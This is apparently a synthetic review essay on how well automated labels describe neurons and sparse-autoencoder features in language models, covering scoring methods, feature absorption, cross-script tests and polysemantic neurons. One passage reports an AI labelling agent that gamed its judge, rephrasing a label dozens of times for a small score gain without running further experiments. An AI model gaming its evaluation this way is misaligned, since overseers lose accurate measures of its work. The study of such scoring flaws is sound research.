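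The team built two tasks of this kind for each of six concepts, including numbers, verbs and places, and used only prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. They swapped whole layers and also groups of neurons. They chose some groups at random, some by taking the neurons with the highest-scoring labels for the concept, and some by taking the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept's words in the test prompts, regardless of their labels.

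Editing neurons chosen by label changed the answers about as often as editing neurons chosen at random. Numbers were the one exception, and even there choosing by label worked far less well than choosing by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best tracked the words accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect.

Choosing neurons by activation had an advantage because it used the test prompts themselves, but that doesn't explain why choosing by label did no better than choosing at random. A better explanation is that the team never found a task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. If GPT-2 XL spreads concepts over hundreds of neurons, even an accurate label for one of them couldn't identify a cause of the model's answer.

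Bills and colleagues had their own causal test, called ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulator's guesses and measured how much the model's predictions changed, compared with replacing them with the neuron's average activation. They found that the correlation score, which takes less compute, was a reasonable substitute, and mostly used that. Ablation scoring checks whether the guesses are close enough to preserve the neuron's effect, but not whether that effect has anything to do with the concept in the label.

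### Harder counterexamples

Later researchers tried to fix both faults, starting with overly broad labels. The most direct check is to write new texts based on the label and see whether they activate the feature, as Huang and colleagues did. When EleutherAI tried this on 300 labels for GPT-2 features, a significant fraction of the labels led to no sentences that activated the feature, although the group noted that this might be partly due to the model used to write the sentences.

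*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two mislabelled features from Neuronpedia. One had a label about web development instructions, but texts written to match the label did not activate the feature at all. The other had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper promotes a rival labelling method, so these cases are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are. They do show that a label can sound like a sensible summary of the examples and still describe the feature badly.

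In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for existing sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. If a label fits these as well, it is too broad. They also revise labels step by step and write them in separate components, partly to handle polysemantic features. Close counterexamples can also reveal that a label fits other features equally well, which random ones can't. McCann (2026) examines this problem in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*.

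### Four measures in place of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, argue that any single score can hide a serious mismatch. They grade each label on four measures:

- Clarity: a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the measure is how well the feature's activations separate them from random texts. This is the closest of the four to label precision.
- Responsiveness: a language model rates real texts for whether they contain the concept, and the measure is how much more strongly the feature responds to those that do.
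- Purity: using the same ratings, the measure is how far strong activations are confined to texts with the concept. This is the closest to label recall.
- Faithfulness: the tester steers the feature to different strengths while the model writes, and the measure is how much more often the concept appears.

Faithfulness is (R_max − R_0) / (1 − R_0), where R_0 is the share of outputs containing the concept when the feature is set to zero and R_max is the highest share at any steering strength. If steering raises the share from 10% to 28%, faithfulness is 0.18/0.90 = 0.2.

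One feature in the study responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Purity and responsiveness are high because the texts that activate the feature contain the word. Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts produces sentences about clothing. A reader who looked only at top-activating examples would find nothing wrong with the label.

Puri and colleagues also tested whether labels with high simulation scores are better labels. They used Transluce's labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Transluce, an interpretability start-up, had trained its labelling model on labels with high simulation scores. The 10% of labels with the highest scores were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Selecting for the score had favoured labels that described one thing the neuron did and left out its other activity.

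The team then compared ways of labelling SAE features in Gemma 2 2B:

| Source of the labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Puri and colleagues, from top-activating examples | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Output tokens that the feature promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Puri and colleagues had tuned their prompts using FADE, which gave their own labels an advantage. The clarity of Neuronpedia's labels fell to 0.29 for a larger SAE with 65,000 features, perhaps because narrower features need more exact descriptions. Neurons in the same model scored only about 0.01 on faithfulness, which fits Huang and colleagues' failure to find a single neuron that could change an answer. SAE features scored 0.21, which is still low for someone hoping to explain behaviour from labels.

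### Labels for what a feature does to the output

The last row of the table is for labels that describe the words a feature makes more likely, not what activates it. These labels had the highest faithfulness and the lowest clarity, as one would expect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that combining two methods of this kind with the usual top-activating examples worked best for predicting both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output.

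For some features, a label based on the input is nearly useless. EleutherAI describes one in the small model Pythia that fires on various function words and punctuation marks. It promotes the tokens "her", "she", "herself" and other forms of that pronoun. Anyone investigating why a model assumed that a nurse was a woman would want to find this feature, but would probably scroll past a label like "function words and punctuation".

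A detection judge can't give the better label proper credit, because "promotes female pronouns" is little help in deciding which texts activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore proposed intervention scoring, which grades a label on how well it describes what happens when someone changes the feature. This method picked up features that their other scores had missed.

### Experts, an agent and a judge

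Another response was to replace the one-shot labelling model with an agent that can run experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early one called MAIA, which labelled parts of image networks by generating pictures, checking the activations and revising the label. Parkhamchuk and Payne built a similar agent for SAE features in late 2025, in the SPAR research programme.

They began by reading the labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, had produced for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B, and judged that 19 (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. The agent could test its hypotheses on new texts, including ones designed to disprove them, and could steer the feature.

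Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the agent with Delphi on 27 features and also had interpretability experts label the same features. The experts could use all of Neuronpedia's tools. The comparison used detection, fuzzing and an embedding score. In fuzzing, the judge sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. The embedding score compares numerical representations of the label and the texts.

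| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The headline comparison in their write-up is 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. But 58% is the experts' detection score, while the other two figures are averages. When the same measure is used for both, the experts trailed the agent by 23 percentage points on detection and by 14 on average.

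Parkhamchuk and Payne regard this as weak evidence that the scores have a ceiling, and that the quality of SAE features may limit them more than the labelling method does. They also say that the judge penalised the experts for being thorough, and their results support this explanation better. Five of the features fired mostly on a single token and should have been the easiest to label, so messy features can't explain why the agent averaged 91.6% on them and the experts only 70.0%.

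For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Any text that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's, so a judge who applied both correctly should have recognised at least as many of the activating texts with the expert's label. Most of the drop must therefore come from the judge's trouble with a more complicated description, unless many of the non-activating texts contained phrases like "to date". For another feature, an expert wrote that it anticipates words related to applications. That label scored 55%, while Delphi's, which described the input, scored 85.5%.

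The agent adapted to the judge. On one feature, it tested four theories and then rephrased its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement, without running any more experiments. It seldom used steering, which didn't raise its score. Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that everything they tried drifted towards gaming the scores.

If a pipeline keeps only the highest-scoring label, the reader sees "so far" and has no reason to expect "to date", because the label with the qualification that might have prompted a second look never reaches the dashboard. The experts' labels were better by Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria, but nobody tested whether people predicted activations more accurately after reading them. OpenAI's human labellers had outscored GPT-4 in 2023, so experts don't always score lower.

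### High scores from random networks

A label can also be accurate when the feature is of no interest. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so that the copies had learned nothing about language. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and graded the labels by fuzzing.

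The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, and were further apart in small models such as the one with 70 million. As a control, the team fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that a repeated word had a different input each time. Scores for that version were close to chance, which shows that the grading could distinguish some structure from none.

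The likely reason is that even a random network receives each word as the same list of numbers every time it appears, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on, for example, "the". The label "the word 'the'" would then be correct, and its high score would be justified. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few distinct tokens. Features from trained networks responded to a wider variety in later layers, as one would expect if the model were building up more abstract concepts, but the average label score did not reflect this difference.

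*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the network. It fixed either the features' directions or their activation patterns at random values, or kept the directions close to their initial values. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Heap and colleagues argue that an average label score can't establish that SAEs learn something useful from trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing useful.

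### What a high score certifies

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested how well one could score without reading the label. For 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real ones. OpenAI's files list the five top-activating excerpts first, so Chen tried a rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 everywhere else. The rule's average correlation was 0.227, and it beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400.

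GPT-4 had not seen the order of the files, so it could not have used that order to get its score. But the comparison shows that a score of that size requires only knowing which excerpts are the active ones. A vague label can be enough to identify those excerpts without indicating which words the neuron responds to. The labels that Huang and colleagues audited had scored far above the rule's average, so this weakness in the scoring can't be the main reason for their errors.

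Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests had a different giveaway: for GPT-2 features, the incorrectly marked excerpts had an average of 3.6 marks and the correct ones 1.9. A rule that counted the marks, given the number in the incorrect excerpts, got 96.9% right on average across the two groups, compared with 83.8% for the language models given the labels. When Chen removed the giveaway and reran one of those models, its accuracy hardly changed, so it had apparently not relied on the giveaway. Chen also found no evidence that published rankings of features or SAEs were wrong. But rankings have other weaknesses. According to Chen, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the settings of the scoring pipeline affect scores more than the type of SAE does.

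A more informative check is to give the judge the wrong label. Chen did this with a commercial model called Jev, using excerpts cut so that their layout offered no clues. Jev's guesses correlated with the real activations at 0.331 on average with the right label and 0.013 with another feature's label. That gap is good evidence that the labels helped, even though 0.331 is far below the 0.8 that OpenAI's best labels scored on an easier test.

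A high score with a control like this shows that the label helps a judge pick out activations in excerpts like those in the test. If the test also included close counterexamples, the label is probably only slightly too broad, if at all. Someone investigating a failing prompt also needs to know whether the label holds for weak activations and unusual text, and whether changing the feature would change the model's answer. They would have to test both on the prompt itself.

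## Labels tested where the right answer is known: first letters and Serbian sentences

Testing a label on unusual text requires someone to decide whether each text fits the label. In most of the audits so far, a language model made that decision, and its errors could look like flaws in the label. Two studies from 2026 used concepts that require much less judgment. One used the first letter of a word, which anyone can check. The other used English and Serbian versions of the same sentences, so the subject matter was the same in both languages.

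### Looking for a feature that matches a letter

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, searched 36 Gemma 2 2B SAEs for features that would deserve a label like "starts with b". They tested the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each prompt gave two example lines, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", before the token. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state identified the first letter correctly 95.8% of the time, so the information was available for an SAE to represent.

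For each letter in each SAE, the team found the features that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter and kept the one that fired on the fewest tokens overall. They called it a match if at least 70% of the tokens it fired on started with the letter. Only 5% of the 936 letter-SAE pairs (26 letters in 36 SAEs) had a match. Nearly all the matches involved a few letters, mainly a, b, f, g and h.

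In the commonest case, 55% of pairs, the feature covered the letter and a lot else. The median feature of this kind fired on 97% of the letter's tokens, but it fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. For a letter with 1,000 tokens, that would be 2,700 firings, 970 of them on tokens that start with the letter. If such a feature had the label "starts with b", then

label precision = 970/1,000 = 0.97

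label recall ≈ 970/2,700 ≈ 0.36

The recall is approximate because it combines two medians, which may come from different features. The paper swaps the terms "precision" and "recall". If an investigator knew only that the feature had fired, the odds would be nearly two to one that the word did not start with b.

In most of the remaining pairs, the feature covered at least one other letter, or the SAE had no reasonably selective feature for the letter. The low match rate doesn't seem to come from how the team picked features. When they instead took the feature with the best F1 for each letter, they got the same feature in 63% of pairs, and still only 5% matched.

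The team asked whether the SAE contained any feature for which the obvious label would be right. They did not audit labels from a dashboard, though a labelling pipeline could easily write "words starting with b" for a feature like the one above. They also counted every token in the vocabulary once. In ordinary text, common words appear far more often than rare ones, so label recall there could be quite different from 0.36. The prompts were all about spelling, so the same features may behave differently on other prompts.

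### Why a broad description looks better than it is

Most of the extra tokens have the letter near the start. The feature for b also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", programming names in which B begins the second word. Across the letters, the chosen feature fired on 25% to 90% of tokens with the letter second but not first, compared with 3% to 27% of tokens with it in neither position.

The label "the letter near the start" isn't much better. Zhang and colleagues tested four fixed descriptions, ranging from "starts with the letter" to "contains the letter". They also showed Claude Haiku 5.5 thirty tokens on which the feature fired and thirty on which it didn't, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words. Over the whole vocabulary, the four fixed descriptions and Haiku's rule all had a median F1 between 0.55 and 0.65.

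The scores were very different on a held-out sample with equal numbers of tokens from each group, rather than the groups' true proportions. "Contains the letter" scored 0.78 and the model's rules 0.73, while "starts with the letter" scored 0.56. One rule for b scored 0.93 on held-out tokens and 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

A made-up example with two groups of tokens shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a feature fires on 3,000 of 30,000 tokens, and a broad label fits 90% of those 3,000 and 15% of the other 27,000.

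| | Balanced sample | Whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Firing tokens that fit the label | 90 of 100 | 2,700 of 3,000 |
| Silent tokens that fit the label | 15 of 100 | 4,050 of 27,000 |
| Label precision | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Label recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The vocabulary has nine silent tokens for every firing one, but the sample has equal numbers of each, so it leaves out eight-ninths of the tokens that a broad label wrongly includes. Balancing the sample doesn't hide a narrow label's mistakes, because those are firing tokens that the label fails to cover, and the sample has plenty of firing tokens. This is why "starts with the letter" scored about the same in both tests.

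On the whole vocabulary, "contains the letter" and "starts with the letter" are about equally poor descriptions of these features. On a balanced sample, "contains the letter" scores much higher, so a pipeline that kept the best-scoring label would put it on the dashboard. Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring on the whole vocabulary. Nobody can list every possible text as they can a vocabulary, but a grader who randomly samples texts on which the feature doesn't fire, and knows how often it does fire, can at least scale the count of non-firing texts back up before calculating the score.

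### Words on which the expected feature is silent

A feature can also fail to fire on words that plainly fit its label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call one common reason "feature absorption". They studied an SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B in which feature 6510 looked like a detector of words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In one prompt full of S-words, it fired on all of them except "short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fired instead.

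The team then switched off features one at a time and measured how much less the model favoured the correct first letter. For "short", switching off feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the part of feature 1085 that pointed in the "starts with S" direction and repeated the test, switching the feature off had little effect. Feature 1085, the feature for "short", had taken over supplying the information that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

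Absorption follows from how people train SAEs. Write s for the direction that means "starts with S" and w for the one that means "short". The model's internal state is s on most S-words and s + w on "short". Suppose the S feature has activation 1 − δ on "short", and the "short" feature has activation 1 and contributes w + δs. The SAE's reconstruction is then

(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w

This is exactly right for every δ between 0 and 1. But the total activation is (1 − δ) + 1 = 2 − δ, and a standard SAE's training penalises total activation. The penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the S feature does not activate on "short". A TopK SAE doesn't have this penalty, but it can use only k features at a time, and leaving out the S feature makes room for another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had released.

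A dashboard can't show this gap, because words that fail to activate the feature never appear among its activating examples. Someone who saw that feature 6510 was inactive on a prompt might conclude that the model wasn't representing the first letter, when that information was in a feature labelled "short", a label that doesn't suggest spelling.

The number of features active at once affects which error is more common. In SAEs with few active features per token, the first-letter features tended to fire only on words with the right letter but to miss many of them, so a first-letter label would have high label recall and low label precision. In SAEs with many active features, the reverse was true. No setting did as well as a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal state.

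### How much absorption explains

In the "short" example, the absorbing feature covers a narrower concept that lies wholly inside the broader one. Zhang and colleagues found that this isn't typical. None of the 7,067 absorbing features in their SAEs lay inside the letter's own feature by their 70% standard, and about half of the tokens the absorbing features fired on did not start with the letter.

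One SAE's feature for s missed 682 of the test tokens that start with s. On 306 of these, including "stasis" and "STOR", a single other feature fired instead. That feature fired on 4,379 tokens, of which 56% start with s. The rest have "st" somewhere else, as in "isStatic" and "RestController". Tokens that start with s and tokens that contain "st" overlap, but neither group contains the other, and the SAE used the "st" feature where they overlap. In the TopK SAEs, when a more specific feature fired in place of the letter's feature, the letter's feature usually still had a positive score but was silent because other features scored higher.

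Absorption was worst in large SAEs that allow few active features. In TopK SAEs with 65,000 features and 20 to 40 active per token, it affected 22% to 32% of the tokens whose first letter the classifier got right. In TopK SAEs of any size with 160 or more active features per token, it affected at most 2.4%. Tian and colleagues found a similar pattern without using labels, by testing features on new texts written to resemble each feature's examples. On average, features fired on 92% to 94% of the new texts in SAEs with 65,000 features, and on 85% to 87% in SAEs with a million. They also found that adding machine-written descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to trigger the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

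But absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens that letter features missed. Many of the others came from languages other than English. The feature for b, for example, misses Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", and in most of these cases no other feature represents the letter either. The model itself seems to encode their first letter only weakly. Someone who reads only the label "starts with b" can't tell that the feature's response might depend on the language.

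### One sentence in several languages and scripts

Researchers can use Serbian to test that dependence for labels about meaning. Serbian speakers write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert between them by fixed rules. Both versions of a sentence have the same words in the same order, so a label about the sentence's topic fits both or neither.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used this to test Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features in Gemma 3 27B. The test used 300 English sentences from news, children's textbooks and travel guides, taken from a public translation benchmark along with their professional Russian and Serbian translations. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each English sentence and translated the paraphrase. Native speakers of each language then checked the paraphrases for changed meaning or unnatural wording, and corrected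 4% of the English ones and 29% of the Serbian ones.

For each sentence, Karne selected features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Those two texts differ in language, script and wording, so a feature that fires on both is probably responding to their meaning. A language model then read the features' labels and discarded about a third of them, mostly because they described spelling, formatting or particular tokens. At layer 53, the deepest layer with labels, this left 1,392 feature-sentence pairs.

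Karne then ran the other versions of each sentence through the model and counted a miss whenever the feature did not fire. These are the miss rates for labels written by Claude Sonnet:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
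| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features failed to fire on about one in fourteen English paraphrases and more than a third of Serbian Cyrillic sentences. They still responded to much of the meaning, since they failed to fire 96% of the time on unrelated sentences in Serbian Cyrillic.

The selection improves the English and Russian figures, because every feature had already fired on one text in each of those languages. Karne therefore treats the gap between them and Serbian as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither version was used to choose the features. At layer 16, the miss rates for the two scripts were indistinguishable. At layer 53, features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48. Smaller models in the same family showed the same pattern. In the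 deepest layer tested in Gemma 3 1B, features missed 49% of the Latin sentences and 58% of the Cyrillic ones.

Karne suspects that the order of the miss rates reflects how often each form appeared in the model's training data. English accounts for 40–45% of the pages in a large public web crawl, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and by one estimate Serbian is written about 70% in Latin and 30% in Cyrillic. These figures fit the results, but Karne had no data on what Gemma was trained on. The model also splits Serbian Cyrillic into more tokens than Latin, about 2.3 per word compared with 2.0, but this explained only about 3% of the variation in how many active features the two versions of a sentence shared. Karne did not repeat that check for the misses.

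### "Olympic athletes"

Claude Sonnet labeled feature 4327 at layer 40 "Olympic athletes", and Gemini labeled it "Olympic athletes and comebacks". One of the 300 sentences is about Maciej Krezel, a visually impaired skier from Poland. The feature fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of this sentence, but not on the Serbian version in Cyrillic.

Whether the label fits depends on whether Paralympians count as Olympic athletes, since a visually impaired skier would normally compete at the Paralympics. If they don't count, the three firings are off-label, and the feature is right only about the Cyrillic version, where it doesn't fire. If they do count, the three firings are correct and the failure to fire on the Cyrillic version is a mistake. On either reading, a label that names only a topic must be wrong about at least one version, because all of them are about the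 same skier.

Someone investigating a bad answer to the Cyrillic version would probably start from a list of active features, and "Olympic athletes" would not be on it. They might reasonably guess that the model had failed to recognise the subject as sport. If they ran the Latin version, the label would reappear, and they would have to abandon that guess or at least look for another feature that had detected sport in the Cyrillic version. Few would think to run the Latin version, because the label mentions neither language nor script.

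Misses also occur on Serbian text in Latin script. A feature labelled "diseases and conditions" fired on a sentence about infectious diseases in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic but not in Serbian Latin.

### Labels that look right on the page

Karne also inspected 60 of the misses by hand, 15 from each layer. The label described the feature's top-activating examples at least partly in 92% of these cases, and fully in 83%. A careful reader of the dashboard would see nothing wrong with most of these labels, because the examples come only from texts on which the feature fired, and the reader can't tell from them that it fails to fire on Serbian.

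That reader would be misinformed rather than anchored, because the page contains almost no evidence against the label. Reading the excerpts more slowly, or with the label covered, wouldn't help much. The reader would need to paste a translation into the text box, which takes a minute but requires having thought of the possibility.

Karne also checked whether the labelled concept was present in the sentence that the feature had missed, and the results complicate the headline numbers. The concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the 60 cases, and clearly present in 42%. One of the clear cases seems to be a feature labelled "musical instruments", which did not fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about how to move a bow. A feature labelled "historical events" fired on every version of a sentence about a photographer who died in hospital except the Cyrillic one, but the label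 doesn't obviously fit that sentence in any language.

These are different errors. If the concept is present and the feature does not fire, label precision falls. If the concept is absent, the label correctly predicts that the feature will not fire on the Serbian sentence, and the errors are the off-label activations in English and Russian. The 34.6% miss rate is therefore not the share of Serbian Cyrillic sentences on which the label's prediction was wrong. Calculating that share would also require knowing how often the concept was present when the feature did fire, but the check covered only misses.

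Karne was the only annotator, knew which script each feature had missed, and could see the label, so the true shares may be lower than 92% and 58%. Seeing the label matters less if the question is how often a label would satisfy a dashboard reader, because dashboard readers see it too.

### What a miss leaves open

The misses reflect the features more than the labelling model. At every layer, the ratio between the two scripts barely changed with labels from Gemini or without filtering features by label. Choosing a better topic for the label would therefore not help, but stating the range over which the label holds would at least warn the reader. Karne suggests drawing the examples for labelling from several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts, but has not tested either idea.

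Karne counted a feature as firing only if it was active on the last token of the sentence, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. A feature that was active on the word for "skier" but not on the last token would count as a miss. Karne chose the last token because it separated related from unrelated sentences more cleanly than averaging over the sentence or taking the maximum. But dashboards show activations on individual tokens throughout a text, so some of these misses might not look like misses there.

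The study also used only 300 sentences in three languages, two of them closely related, and tested only Neuronpedia labels on Gemma models. More distant languages could show larger gaps, but nobody has yet checked with this method.

When an expected label is missing, it is hard to tell whether the model lost the concept or represented it with other features. Karne notes that when a specific feature fails to fire, a more general one may fire in its place. A "sport" feature might have represented the skier in Cyrillic, much as the "short" feature represented the letter S. On average across layers, 73% of the features active on a Serbian sentence in either script were active in both, so much of the content probably survives the change of alphabet. Karne did not check which features fired when the expected one was missing. Until someone does, a missing label is weak evidence that the model missed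 the concept.

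## Neurons with more than one use

Even when the expected label appears in a list of active neurons, it may name only one of the things that make the neuron fire. Suppose a neuron has two uses, and one produces stronger activations. That use supplies all the top-activating examples, so the labelling model names only that use. The dashboard then shows the label next to the same examples, and the reader sees no sign of the other use.

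A second use can vanish even when it is as strong as the first, so long as it is rarer. If it accounts for a share q of the strongest activations, the chance that none of 20 examples comes from it is roughly

(1 − q)²⁰

This is 36% when q is 5%, and 82% when q is 1%. One or two stray excerpts may not help either. The labelling model has to describe in a few words what the excerpts have in common, so it will probably ignore the strays or give a vague label like "proper nouns".

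### Hockey players, Canada and section headings

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found several such neurons in the Pythia language models. One neuron in the smallest model fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. But when the team ran 10 billion tokens through the model, 16 of the neuron's 20 top-activating examples were of the letters "he" in German words that start with "Schönhe". A label written from those examples would be about German, so it would not help a reader understand why the neuron fired on a maths problem.

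The team also searched for neurons that pick out people by occupation, and found some that fired on the names of athletes in one particular sport. "Hockey players" would have been a natural label for one of them. The team then calculated each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary. Most of the athlete neurons responded to anything connected with their sport, but the hockey neuron seemed to be about Canada. The original test couldn't have shown this because it used only people's names. An investigator who relied on the label "hockey players" and saw the neuron fire on a question about Canadian tax law might conclude that the model had mistaken a tax for a hockey player.

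Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. The team had compared titles with random other text, where headings are rare. As a made-up example, suppose a million tokens include 1,000 in titles and 1,500 in headings, and the neuron fires on all of these and nothing else. A random sample of 1,000 non-title tokens would contain only one or two from headings, so label recall for "paper titles" would look nearly perfect when it is really 0.40. Balancing the sample by whether the concept is present makes narrow labels look better than they are, just as balancing by whether the feature fired did for broad labels in the first-letter tests.

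### Five labels in place of one

If one label hides a second use, an obvious remedy is to write several. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this in four steps:

1. Run web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens, and average the neuron's activation over each excerpt.
2. Take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of those averages, not just the very highest.
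3. Use a second model to turn each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sort the excerpts into five groups of similar ones.
4. From each group, give Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 excerpts with the highest averages, with the peak tokens in square brackets, and ask what they share.

PRISM produces five labels per neuron and measures how similar they are to one another. It uses low similarity as a sign that the neuron is polysemantic.

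OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. These look like separate uses, but a response to indefinite articles could conceivably explain all three labels, since phrases like "a dozen", "a year" and "a wonderful experience" all start with one.

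PRISM can't count the neurons with more than one meaning, because it always produces five labels, even for a neuron with one use. It measures only how similar the five labels are. They were most similar for SAE features from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models, as one would hope. Similarity did not consistently rise or fall with depth in the network.

Kopf and colleagues graded each label by having a language model write texts that fit it, then comparing the neuron's activations on those texts with its activations on ordinary text. The score is the chance that a random fitting text activates the neuron more than a random ordinary one, so a label no better than chance scores 0.50.

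| Neurons or features | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Earlier single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The single labels for GPT-2 XL are OpenAI's, and those in the other rows come from the method that combines a feature's inputs with its outputs. The first column favors PRISM because the best of any five labels will tend to beat a single label. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels borrowed from other neurons as a control, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's real labels. PRISM's best label scored well above that, at 0.85, so it carries information about the neuron. But PRISM's average label was no better than OpenAI's single one, and PRISM did not help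 at all on SAE features. Averaging over 512 tokens may be part of the reason, because a feature that fires on one word hardly changes the average.

This score is closer to label precision than to label recall, because the test texts come from the labels. The test therefore leaves out any use that none of the five labels mentions. The score doesn't measure how many of the neuron's activations the five labels cover together, which is what a reader would most like to know about them.

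PRISM itself can also miss a neuron's rare uses, and is better at separating the common ones. A use that accounts for 1% of the strong excerpts would supply about ten of the 1,000. Those ten are unlikely to form their own group when there are only five, and within a larger group they would have to rank among the top 20 to be shown to Gemini.

Even for common uses, people and models can label the same excerpts differently. One of the paper's co-authors labeled the groups of excerpts for six neurons or features without seeing the machine's labels. For one varied neuron in GPT-2 XL, both sets of labels mentioned US presidents and special occasions, but the human labels also included "separation" and "encryption", while the machine's included recollection and personal experiences.

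*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of labels vary. One language model writes a broad explanation from the strongest examples, a second breaks it into simple conditions, and a clustering step groups similar conditions. Another model then rewrites each group's label over about five rounds, using feedback on how well the previous version predicted the activations. The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.52 to 0.62 in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. On average, the method found 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These averages depend on how similar two conditions must be to count as one meaning. The method starts from strong activations, so it too may miss a rare use.

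### The case that researchers misread polysemantic neurons

How many uses a neuron has depends on what counts as one use. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been counting uses badly. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had earlier started OpenAI's project to label neurons. That project found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

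The essay revisits the examples that convinced many researchers that single neurons respond to unrelated things. The most famous was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, gives its new interpretation, that the neuron responds to a V shape cats and cars share. Another example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination. He attributes most of the tangling in InceptionV1's last layer to its architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

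For language models, the essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which a neuron's positive and negative activations were counted as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata says these figures depend on how many of the weaker activations one examines and on what one counts as a single thing. He included them partly because early readers wanted a rough number.

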